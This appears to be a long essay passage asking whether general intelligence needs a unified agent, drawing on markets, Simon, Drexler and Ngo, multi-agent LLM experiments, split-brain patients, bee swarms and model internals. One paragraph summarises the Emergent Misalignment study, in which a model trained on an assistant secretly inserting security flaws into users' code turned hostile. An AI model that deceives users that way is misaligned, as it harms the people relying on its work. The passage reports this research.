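Some social scientists think the comparison between AI and institutions is more than an analogy. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are the same kind of thing as writing, markets and bureaucracies, and that people are wrong to think of them as intelligent agents. A price summarises many facts about supply and demand in a usable form but loses most of the detail. An election result similarly summarises opinions and, on this view, a language model summarises text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is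 therefore drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

They also warn that a useful summary can hide what matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

If they are right, a language model is a counterexample to the idea that wide competence needs an agent. But they say that markets and bureaucracies work only because individual humans can observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and invent new goals. For the same reason, law is weak evidence about what limited parts can do together. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't acquire these abilities, though in early 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from having them.

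Their argument works best for a model that only answers questions. An AI agent built on the same model may depend on a summary of human culture for its knowledge, but it can still select actions for their effects. A person who learned everything from books would also depend on other people's knowledge and would still be an agent. The same system can be both a social technology and an agent, as List and Pettit would say of a company.

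### Whether the invisible hand is an agent

Markets often seem to resist attempts to control them. If a government caps the price of bread, queues form, the loaves get worse and some customers secretly pay the baker extra. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is a metaphor, but someone could take it literally and test markets for signs of agency that don't require a mind or a headquarters. The table applies four such tests to a market and, for comparison, to a river.

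| Test | A market | A river |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: does it last and adapt as conditions change? | Trade continues under new laws and with new products | The water keeps flowing as rainfall and the land change |
| Memory: does its past affect its behaviour in ways that no single participant explains? | Stocks, contracts and debts shape later trades | The bed it has carved shapes where it flows |
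| Structured response: do different interventions have different effects? | A price cap leads to queues, and a ban leads to smuggling | A dam creates a lake, and a flood wall sends more water downstream |
| Recovery: does the pattern return after a disruption? | When a currency collapses, people trade in goods or foreign money | When engineers remove a dam, the river flows through the valley again |

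Both the market and the river pass all four tests. The tests are a good way to check whether a process is robust in Critch's sense, and the results matter to anyone who plans to cap a price. But they don't show that either process selects actions because of their expected effects.

The causal test from *Discovering Agents* is stricter, because a system passes only if changing the results of its actions would change its behavior. If the market were an agent whose goal was to use resources well, it would move away from a fuel once scientists discovered that the fuel does more damage than it is worth. But Farrell and colleagues point out that prices may leave out harms such as carbon emissions, and that a state has to add them, for example with a tax. Nothing in the market responds to the total damage, because buyers and sellers respond to what the fuel costs them.

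A defender of the view that a market is an agent could reply that it has a narrower goal, such as making traders better off. That goal fits more of the evidence, but the traders' own goals already predict the same behaviour. To show that the market is an agent in addition to the traders, the defender would have to find a case in which the market kept pursuing its goal after the traders stopped gaining from it.

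## Whether hard tasks can be divided among limited parts

A market can divide the job of saving tin among thousands of businesses because each needs only one number from the others, the price. In other tasks, the parts must share much more information. A translator may have to choose a word on page 300 of a novel that fits what a character was hiding on page 10, and a single number could not convey that. How far a hard task can be divided among limited parts therefore depends on how much each part must know about the others' work.

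### Parts that hardly affect one another

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the classic account by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat from a hot cubicle spreads through its room within hours but takes days to change the temperature of the room next door. By then, only the first room's average temperature affects the second room.

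Some tasks can be divided among groups that know little about each other's work. The crew building a bridge's piers makes hundreds of decisions that the deck crew never hears about. The deck crew needs to know how high the piers will be and how much they can carry. If soft ground at the bank changes the height, someone can pass on the new figure in a sentence.

Simon also imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time they add a part, Tempus finishes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts. Hora finishes a group about nine times in ten and loses only a few parts when she doesn't. Simon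 calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though a more exact calculation gives about 2,000.

Simon assumed in his story that a watch can be divided into groups of parts that hold together. He used it to explain why complex things often consist of parts within parts: they are more likely to get finished if they have stable intermediate stages. He also allowed that complex systems without this structure may exist and largely escape our understanding. His argument is a good reason to look for a way to divide a hard task, but it doesn't guarantee that every task can be divided.

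### Who draws the boundaries

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly, and used the post he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. His objection is similar to Fodor's worry that any belief may be relevant to any other.

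Yet Ngo did share some of the work. Drexler commented on early drafts, and Ngo changed his summary as a result. A critic can improve an essay without knowing everything its author knows. But unlike someone making one part of a watch, the critic also has to read the whole draft and form an overall impression of it.

Ngo's stronger objection is to people fixing each module's role in advance. He accepts that an advanced AI system could consist of modules. But he thinks that if people have to specify or even understand what each module does, the system will perform worse than one that learned its own internal structure, because nobody knows enough about good thinking to design it. Drexler's model requires each service to perform a known task. Without that condition, Ngo points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

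He adds that people use mostly the same faculties for everything they do. A service that reviews contracts and one that answers patients' letters would both have to understand language, dates and people's motives, so building those abilities once may take less work. Experience with language models largely supports this, since developers now train one broad model and give its copies different jobs. But this doesn't fully support either side. The copies can work as bounded services, as Drexler wanted, but they do the work well because each has the same broad knowledge, rather than only the part its job requires.

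Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that one model trained on many different tasks has to compromise between them, while a system that sends each task to a specialist avoids this compromise. In their analysis, a learner's error after $N$ examples shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of separate quantities that might matter. Halving the error takes about $2^D$ times as many examples, which is 1,024 times for a general learner facing ten quantities but only four times for a specialist whose task depends on two.

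This comparison puts the general learner at a disadvantage. It assumes that someone has divided the tasks perfectly and that the system almost never sends one to the wrong specialist, while the general learner has no chance to discover the same structure. Ngo expects dividing and directing the work to be difficult. He thinks an overseer that combined modules for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how well a divided overseer would compete with an undivided one.

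### A million steps without an error

Dividing a hard task among limited parts has had one striking success, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports solving the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

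The new system gave each move to fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received a general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new positions. Copies kept answering independently until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other, and the system passed that answer to the copies for the next step. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because they suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

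Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The step then comes out right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by $p/(1-p)$, much as each independent test did in the generate-and-select loop. The chance of completing a million steps is the probability of a right answer at each step, raised to the power of a million.

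| Accuracy of each vote | Required lead ($k$) | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 91% |

The required lead, $k$, grows very slowly with the length of the task. At 99% accuracy, raising $k$ from 4 to 5 would allow a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. But the steps must be small. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, it would get them all right about 43 times in a million, about as rarely as Tempus finished a watch. The right answer would then hardly ever collect enough votes. The actual model made about one error in a thousand moves when its answers were short, and with $k=3$ the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

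The formula assumes that the votes err independently, which is a strong assumption about copies of one model. In a trial, two runs over the same 10,000 steps never went wrong on the same step. But in the full run a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time at just one step in the million, a lead of three votes would get that step right only 23% of the time and a lead of ten only 2%, so more voting would make the whole run more likely to fail.

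The model also didn't have to find a way to divide the task, because every copy received the strategy with its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they note that models often suggest the same strategy unprompted. The task is also unusually easy to divide, because a copy needs to know only the strategy, the last move and where the disks are, and nothing else about the half a million moves before it. No such summary would be enough to continue a half-finished essay. Nothing unexpected happens in the Towers of Hanoi either, whereas Soares's argument about long tasks was about unforeseen obstacles.

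The experiment is therefore strong evidence that one agent doesn't have to carry out a long task from beginning to end, but weak evidence that limited parts could plan it. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address planning with a version in which some copies propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or would take too much computation to split.

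### Teams on parallel and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on more realistic tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the members worked separately and the system simply combined their results. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In the third, they debated as equals, and the fourth had both a coordinator and some direct discussion among members. Every arrangement had the same tools, and each team shared the same total number of reasoning rounds that a single agent had to itself.

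| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, from the worst kind to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, using teams changed performance by −0.3%, but this figure hides important differences between tasks. In the financial tasks, one member could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In the planning tasks, however, each action changes what the player can do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to the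 recipe and another to checking the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third member had anything useful to do.

We would expect this from Simon's account. Difficulty explains much less, since Kim and colleagues gave the financial and planning tasks almost the same complexity score. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

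Kim and colleagues report that mistakes grew 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the growth in mistakes had no statistically significant effect on performance. A coordinator who checks the work may well help, but the 17.2 and 4.4 figures are poor evidence of how much.

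To explain what goes wrong in teams, Kim and colleagues used a classification by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that groups 14 kinds of failure into poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. All three could happen in the town's chain of offices. A contract might leave out the height of the piers, a surveyor who knew about the soft bank might not tell the planners, or an inspector might approve concrete without crushing a sample. The engineer who works alone has no colleagues to leave uninformed, but she could easily approve untested concrete.

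Doubling a team from 8 to 16 members raises the number of pairs that can miscommunicate from 28 to 120. The software engineer Fred Brooks made a similar point about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents developed applications, and the amount of text each agent used was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger ones. This result doesn't show whether the larger teams produced better software.

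### The same effort without a team

Five debating agents make at least five times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once. If the team does better, the extra computation may be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. One of them compared three arrangements on 14 combinations of model and test:

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
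|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five agents that debate | 71.5% |
| Five separate answers and a vote | 74.7% |

The last row of the table weakens the evidence that the debate was useful. Five of the nine studies compared teams with both a single answer and a vote among several answers from one model. Teams beat the single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the comparison was with the vote. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so we can't infer from these numbers how often teams help in general.

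A vote among separate answers is also a composed process, although its parts never communicate. So the results are stronger evidence against having the parts communicate than against using several parts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as an architect, then her birthplace, then that town's first mayor.

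They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that team members pass on after reading $C$. A theorem from information theory gives

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. But the theorem compares readers who make perfect use of what they have, and language models often overlook or misuse what is in front of them.

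The table shows average results across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | The five kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 28–37% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 33–39% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39–42% |

With only 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. With 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead on average, but with 10,000 the best teams had almost caught up. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random fragments, the single agent did better, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps was clearly ahead. Dividing the work can therefore help when a single agent has too much misleading material to deal with.

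The single agent and the team often succeeded on different questions. In one comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. Choosing between answers more accurately may therefore sometimes raise scores more than improving how the answers are produced.

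### When each part sees only some of the problem

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication between agents can help: the agents have different information, an outside check can separate good changes from bad ones, or the agents are different models that make different mistakes. The first condition matters most for composed processes, because nobody in a market or a large firm has all the information.

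A test of whether a task can be divided among limited parts used five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose among four candidates. All five copies saw the same four clues favouring the wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of the six clues favouring the right one.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One copy that sees every clue | 92.5% |
| A random guess | 25.0% |
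| Debate in which the messages come from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate among copies that each see some of the clues | 18.2% |
| A vote among those copies without any discussion | 7.7% |

Debate was better than voting but worse than guessing. The copies mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the problems. A copy that chose the wrong candidate changed its mind only 4% of the time when its four partners agreed with it. Irrelevant messages did less harm, apparently because they didn't reinforce the shared mistake. Human groups often fail on such tasks too, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

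Both this model and DeepSeek-R1 14B, which did even worse in a smaller test, are weak by current standards, so the results show how communication can fail but don't show that it must. Making each copy list its clues before the discussion would probably help a great deal. But one copy could then read the complete list and answer alone, so the copies would share the work of supplying clues but not the work of judging them.

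In games, judgement can be hard to divide. Kofman, Campitelli and Levin studied a form of chess in which each piece is a separate agent with a limited view of the board and considerable autonomy. The play can look purposeful although no piece is directing the game. But chess allows only one move per turn, so any such system needs a way to choose which piece moves. It also needs a way to find sacrifices. Giving up a knight may win the game three moves later because of a bishop on the far side of the board, but a program that examined only the knight's surroundings would move the threatened knight to safety.

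A divided system could still play good chess, since the pieces could exchange information about the whole board, but the more they exchange, the less limited each one is. Crews building a bridge's piers can ignore most of what the deck crews do, while in a sharp chess position almost any piece may matter to any other.

### Scores that belong to the whole system

Early 2026 results on ARC-AGI-2, the set of unfamiliar puzzles that Fourati used to support his measure, are weak evidence against composition. On 3 February, a composed system built around existing language models led with 72.9%. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which appeared to be a single model, reached 84.6%. But Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, so some of the work of generating and comparing candidates had moved from outside developers' software into Google's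 own product. The results are better evidence that a buyer can't tell from a product's name and its final answer how many processes produced that answer.

A later test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that a player must learn by trial and error. Suppose a model scored 60% on such games with simple software around it, and 95% with software that kept better track of what the model had already tried.

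The same model would have played in both cases, so the difference of 35 points would come from the surrounding software. But the software would presumably score close to zero without the model, so the difference wouldn't mean that the software was responsible for 35% of the intelligence. Similarly, the expert who can't form new memories can finish a project that lasts for weeks only if she keeps a good notebook, but nobody could divide the finished project into her share and the notebook's.

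A model that can learn most of the games with only simple software isn't a very limited part. Good software can make such a model more capable, but that doesn't show that the same software would do much for weak models. This hardly matters to someone choosing a system, but it matters a great deal for the claim that limited parts are enough.

### An experiment that changes one part at a time

Finished systems differ in too many ways at once to show which part matters most. Researchers could learn more by holding the total cost, the tools and the information constant while changing who divides the work. The tasks would need to come from many fields and include some that are hard to divide as well as some that are easy. The parts would need to be unable to do the tasks alone, even with one another's tools. The same parts would carry out plans written by a human expert, by a strong model and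 by the parts themselves. Researchers would compare the results with those of a strong model working alone at the same total cost, which could use some of its budget to generate several answers and vote among them.

If the limited parts succeeded only with the expert's plans, they would be like the copies that solved the Towers of Hanoi. If a strong model's plans worked as well as the expert's but the parts' own plans failed, most of the general intelligence would be in the planner, which would support Soares's suspicion that one service has to keep it. The result would favour Drexler if the limited parts divided tasks well themselves and came close to the strong model on new tasks, particularly those that looked hardest to divide.

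The researchers should then give every system a second set of tasks from a field new to all of them. A system with fixed parts might do well on the first set because its builders happened to choose the right specialists. To do well on the second, it would have to identify which specialists it lacked and create them.

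## How unified brains, insect colonies and language models are

Researchers have found divisions inside both language models and brains. Yet a strong model working alone would be the undivided system in that experiment, and people who think general intelligence needs a unified agent usually have the human brain in mind. Researchers have also found that a honeybee swarm, though made up of many separate animals, makes decisions in much the same way as a brain.

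### A brain cut in two

The brain's left hemisphere mainly controls the right hand and receives what a person sees to the right of where she is looking. The right hemisphere does the same for the left side. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. The hemispheres communicate mainly through a thick bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum. Since the 1940s, surgeons have cut this bundle in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading.

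In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested some of these patients by showing things to one hemisphere at a time. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic results. Patients shown an object on the left often said they had seen nothing, but could pick it out with their left hand. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. Many textbooks concluded that the operation leaves two conscious agents in one head.

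Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients and got a different result. In five experiments, the patients had to locate, identify or compare shapes and pictures. They couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right, but they could report a shape on either side by speaking or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. Jarrett (2017) summarises the experiments in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*.

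Volz, Hillyard and colleagues reply in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) that two separate agents could produce the same results by cooperating. Either hemisphere can control either arm for simple pointing, and some connections deeper in the brain survive the operation. The hemispheres can also learn to send each other cues through tiny movements. A patient called LB could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". Another patient, who saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, drew a fire and then a dog rather than a hot dog.

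Separating the hemispheres helped with some tasks. Split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when researchers spread the display across both sides of the visual field, as if each hemisphere were searching half of it. People with intact brains did not get this benefit.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on three new patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The table shows how many answers each patient got right.

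| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the place touched, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Find the matching place on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

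The three patients with complete cuts showed the classic division between the hemispheres, while BT, whose cut was partial, performed as if his whole corpus callosum were intact. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, found a matching pattern in brain scans. Patients with a partial cut kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, while a complete cut disrupted it.

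These are small numbers, and the patients had different amounts of time to recover. BT took the full set of tests about seven years after his operation, while the others took theirs between six months and three years after. Pinto's patients had also lived with the cut for many years, so recovery may explain part of the disagreement. But BT's result is surprising, because Bekir and her co-authors had expected him to fail every task that didn't involve vision.

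A narrow connection can be enough for two large parts of a brain to act as one. Even patients with a complete cut between the hemispheres mostly behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged. This is good evidence that general intelligence can survive with much less integration than a healthy brain has. It is weak evidence that general intelligence can arise from composed processes, though, because half a human brain is still fairly capable on its own.

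De Haan and colleagues leave open how many conscious agents there are, and mention that some philosophers have suggested the number need not be whole. They also propose a test in which a patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining something, and a scanner would try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, since two agents with the same memories may well have the same favourites.

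### One message for every specialist

Many specialised processes in a brain run at the same time, mostly without access to one another's work. *Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains how they work together. The processes compete to put their results into a shared workspace, which has room for very little. The workspace then broadcasts the winning result to all of them.

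Suppose a woman is planning dinner while driving home. Her brain keeps the car in its lane without her thinking about it. When she smells smoke, the smell displaces dinner from the workspace, and she can use almost all her abilities to deal with the smoke. She remembers a strange noise from that morning, listens to the engine, looks for somewhere to stop and warns her passenger.

Supporters of the unified view can point out that the workspace gives the whole brain one current topic, so what a person has just learned can affect everything they do next. The workspace may also help with Fodor's problem of how a mind finds the relevant facts. Murray Shanahan and Baars argued in 2005 that no single process has to search everything a person knows, because each specialized process can test whether the message is relevant to it. When a man with a wet cellar thinks about the water, that thought also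 reaches whatever part of his brain remembers his water bill.

Supporters of the composed view can reply that nothing in the workspace understands the message or decides what to do about it. The workspace is like a town noticeboard with room for one notice. The specialists supply the content and do all the work, much as Minsky imagined.

Both are right, because the theory describes one pool of information that many parts use. As with Fodor's argument, it doesn't follow that those parts have the same goals.

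### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony becomes crowded, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues worked out how the swarm chooses one:

1. A scout finds a hollow and inspects its size, its entrance and its height above the ground.
2. She returns and dances on the surface of the swarm. The dance consists of repeated runs that indicate the direction and distance of the site, and she makes more runs for a better site.
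3. Other scouts follow her directions, inspect the site for themselves and dance for it if they find it good.
4. Each scout dances less after every trip and eventually stops.
5. Scouts from rival sites butt a dancer with their heads and give a short beep, which makes her more likely to stop.
6. When about 20 to 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they have a quorum. They return and signal the others to warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off.

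The fourth step magnifies differences in quality. Suppose a scout makes 90 runs after her first trip to an excellent hollow and 15 fewer after each later trip, for a total of 315. A scout who starts with 30 runs for a mediocre hollow, and whose count falls by the same amount each trip, makes 45. The excellent hollow gets three times as much advertising at first but seven times as much in total.

The fifth step prevents stalemates. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals mainly from scouts marked at the other box. After a swarm had decided, scouts gave the signal to dancers for both boxes, apparently because it was time to leave.

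A simplified version of their model shows why this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of scouts that support two equally good sites, and $u$ the share that supports neither. Scouts discover a site at rate $\gamma$, recruit others at rate $\rho$, lose interest at rate $\alpha$ and stop their rivals at rate $\sigma$:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\gamma u+\rho ua-\alpha a-\sigma ab$$

The equation for $b$ is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Subtracting it gives the change in the first site's lead:

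$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt}=(\rho u-\alpha)(a-b)$$

A small lead therefore grows only if the uncommitted share of scouts, $u$, is greater than $\alpha/\rho$. With $\rho=1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, that threshold is 20%. Without stop signals, a tie leaves only 16% of scouts uncommitted, so any small lead shrinks back to a tie. Stop signals with $\sigma=1$ raise that share to 38%, so whichever site happens to get ahead will win.

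Neuroscientists use similar models for how a monkey judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. One group of neurons becomes more active as evidence for "left" builds up, and another does the same for "right". Each group inhibits the other, and the monkey responds when one reaches a threshold. Most scouts visit only one site, so the swarm, like the brain, compares options between groups rather than inside any single member. We therefore can't tell from how a system reaches a decision whether it is one agent or many.

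Honeybee swarms are good at choosing a nest site. In an experiment that Seeley and Buhrman published in 2001, swarms chose the best of five boxes in four out of five trials. Just as Korsgaard's woman has only one body, a swarm has only one queen and will die without her, so it has a reason to agree on one site.

But evolution set which hollows the scouts prefer. If researchers move the best box, the swarm will fly in a different direction, so it passes the causal test from *Discovering Agents* for the goal of reaching such a hollow. If these hollows began to kill colonies in winter, the scouts would still recommend them. For the goal of surviving, only the swarm and evolution together would pass, much like the thermostat and its designers.

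The swarm's competence is also very narrow. A colony can find food, keep its young warm and choose a home, but it can't take up an unfamiliar kind of task. It seldom chooses a home, so it has little chance to learn from the choice. The swarm is strong evidence that limited parts can make a good decision together without a leader, but not that they can reach general intelligence.

### A workspace inside a language model

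A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each fragment of text, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer can read and change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of this list that the model could put into words. They measured how much a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that fragment and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

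$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers for fragment $t$ at layer $\ell$. The researchers can use this average to translate these numbers into a ranking of the words they make the model more likely to say, now or later. J-space is their name for the part of the model's internal state that a few such words can describe.

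For example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to count to five and introspect deeply. It answered with only the numbers. But "halfway" and "done" ranked highly as it counted, though neither word was in the request or the answer. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked highly.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning, as we would expect if the J-space were a workspace. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new principles from the J-space undid most of the improvement. So what the model was ready to say influenced what it did, which is one of the connections a unified agent needs.

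Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole system the theory describes. A language model has no clearly separate specialists, and it broadcasts in one pass through its layers, whereas the brain uses loops. Their method also misses many ideas that take more than one fragment of text to express. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report changed while they were commenting on it, partly because of their questions.

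The findings support the unified view in one respect, because much of the model's harder reasoning seems to depend on one shared pool of information. But nobody designed that pool or put anything in charge of it.

### Arguments within one model

The text that reasoning models write before they answer can look much less unified. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind Evans and colleagues' claim that such models hold internal debates. The experiments compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions and changed their point of view, even when their texts were not longer. In the text for one chemistry problem, a second AI model acting as a judge identified five speakers, including a sceptic who checked the others' assumptions.

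To find out whether this style mattered, the researchers looked inside a small model based on DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or weakened it while the model played a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$.

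| Setting of the feature | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled the model's accuracy, but weakening it lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, so the feature was probably contributing little to this game before the researchers strengthened it. Strengthening it also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. The model may therefore have improved by expressing surprise and rechecking its arithmetic, without simulating another person.

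Training experiments give better evidence that dialogue helps. Some copies of a small model learned to solve problems as a conversation, and others as a monologue. Both groups then trained on the number game, with rewards for right answers and a standard format. After 40 rounds, the conversation group solved about 38% of problems and the monologue group 28%. With another model, the scores after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. However, these were very small models on a simple task.

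Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a simulated group or one mind that imagines a group. Either way, one model produces all the voices, so the experiments are weak evidence for composed processes.

### The model and its characters

If one model can produce several speakers, the goals in its text may belong to the speakers rather than to the model. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues for something like this. A language model given the start of a detective story can write a detective who wants to catch the killer and a killer who wants to escape, and the model need not have either goal. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator and the characters are simulacra. On this view, an AI agent that books a train ticket is a helpful character the model is simulating.

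*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate how the text of a conversation can fit many characters, with each new answer ruling some of them out. A person answering the questions thinks of an object first, but a model may answer them all without having settled on one. If the user asks several times, from the same point in the conversation, what the object is, the model may name a different one each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. The example is less convincing for a reasoning model, which could write down its choice before the first question.

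Some later experiments support the idea that training selects a character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen with a model trained on examples in which users asked for the unsafe code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the first set of examples suggested an assistant who would deceive people. OpenAI researchers later found internal features connected with such characters, and could make a model's answers more or less harmful by adjusting those features.

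Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model's assistant character can become more than another role it plays. They compared a model trained only to continue text with a version trained further to act as an assistant. In the assistant version, the assistant's reactions, such as concern for the user, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a different character, the J-space marked its answers as fictional.

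The model may now be simulating an actor who plays other parts, as a supporter of janus could argue. But if the same character is present in nearly everything the model does, it makes little practical difference whether we attribute the goals to the character or to the model. The distinction is still useful for a model that is easily led into other roles, because its goals then change while its knowledge stays the same.

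### Which kinds of unity they have

The table applies the four senses of "unified" to these systems.

| System | One body | One set of goals | One store of knowledge | Continuity over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy brain | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, though specialists keep much of their work to themselves | Yes |
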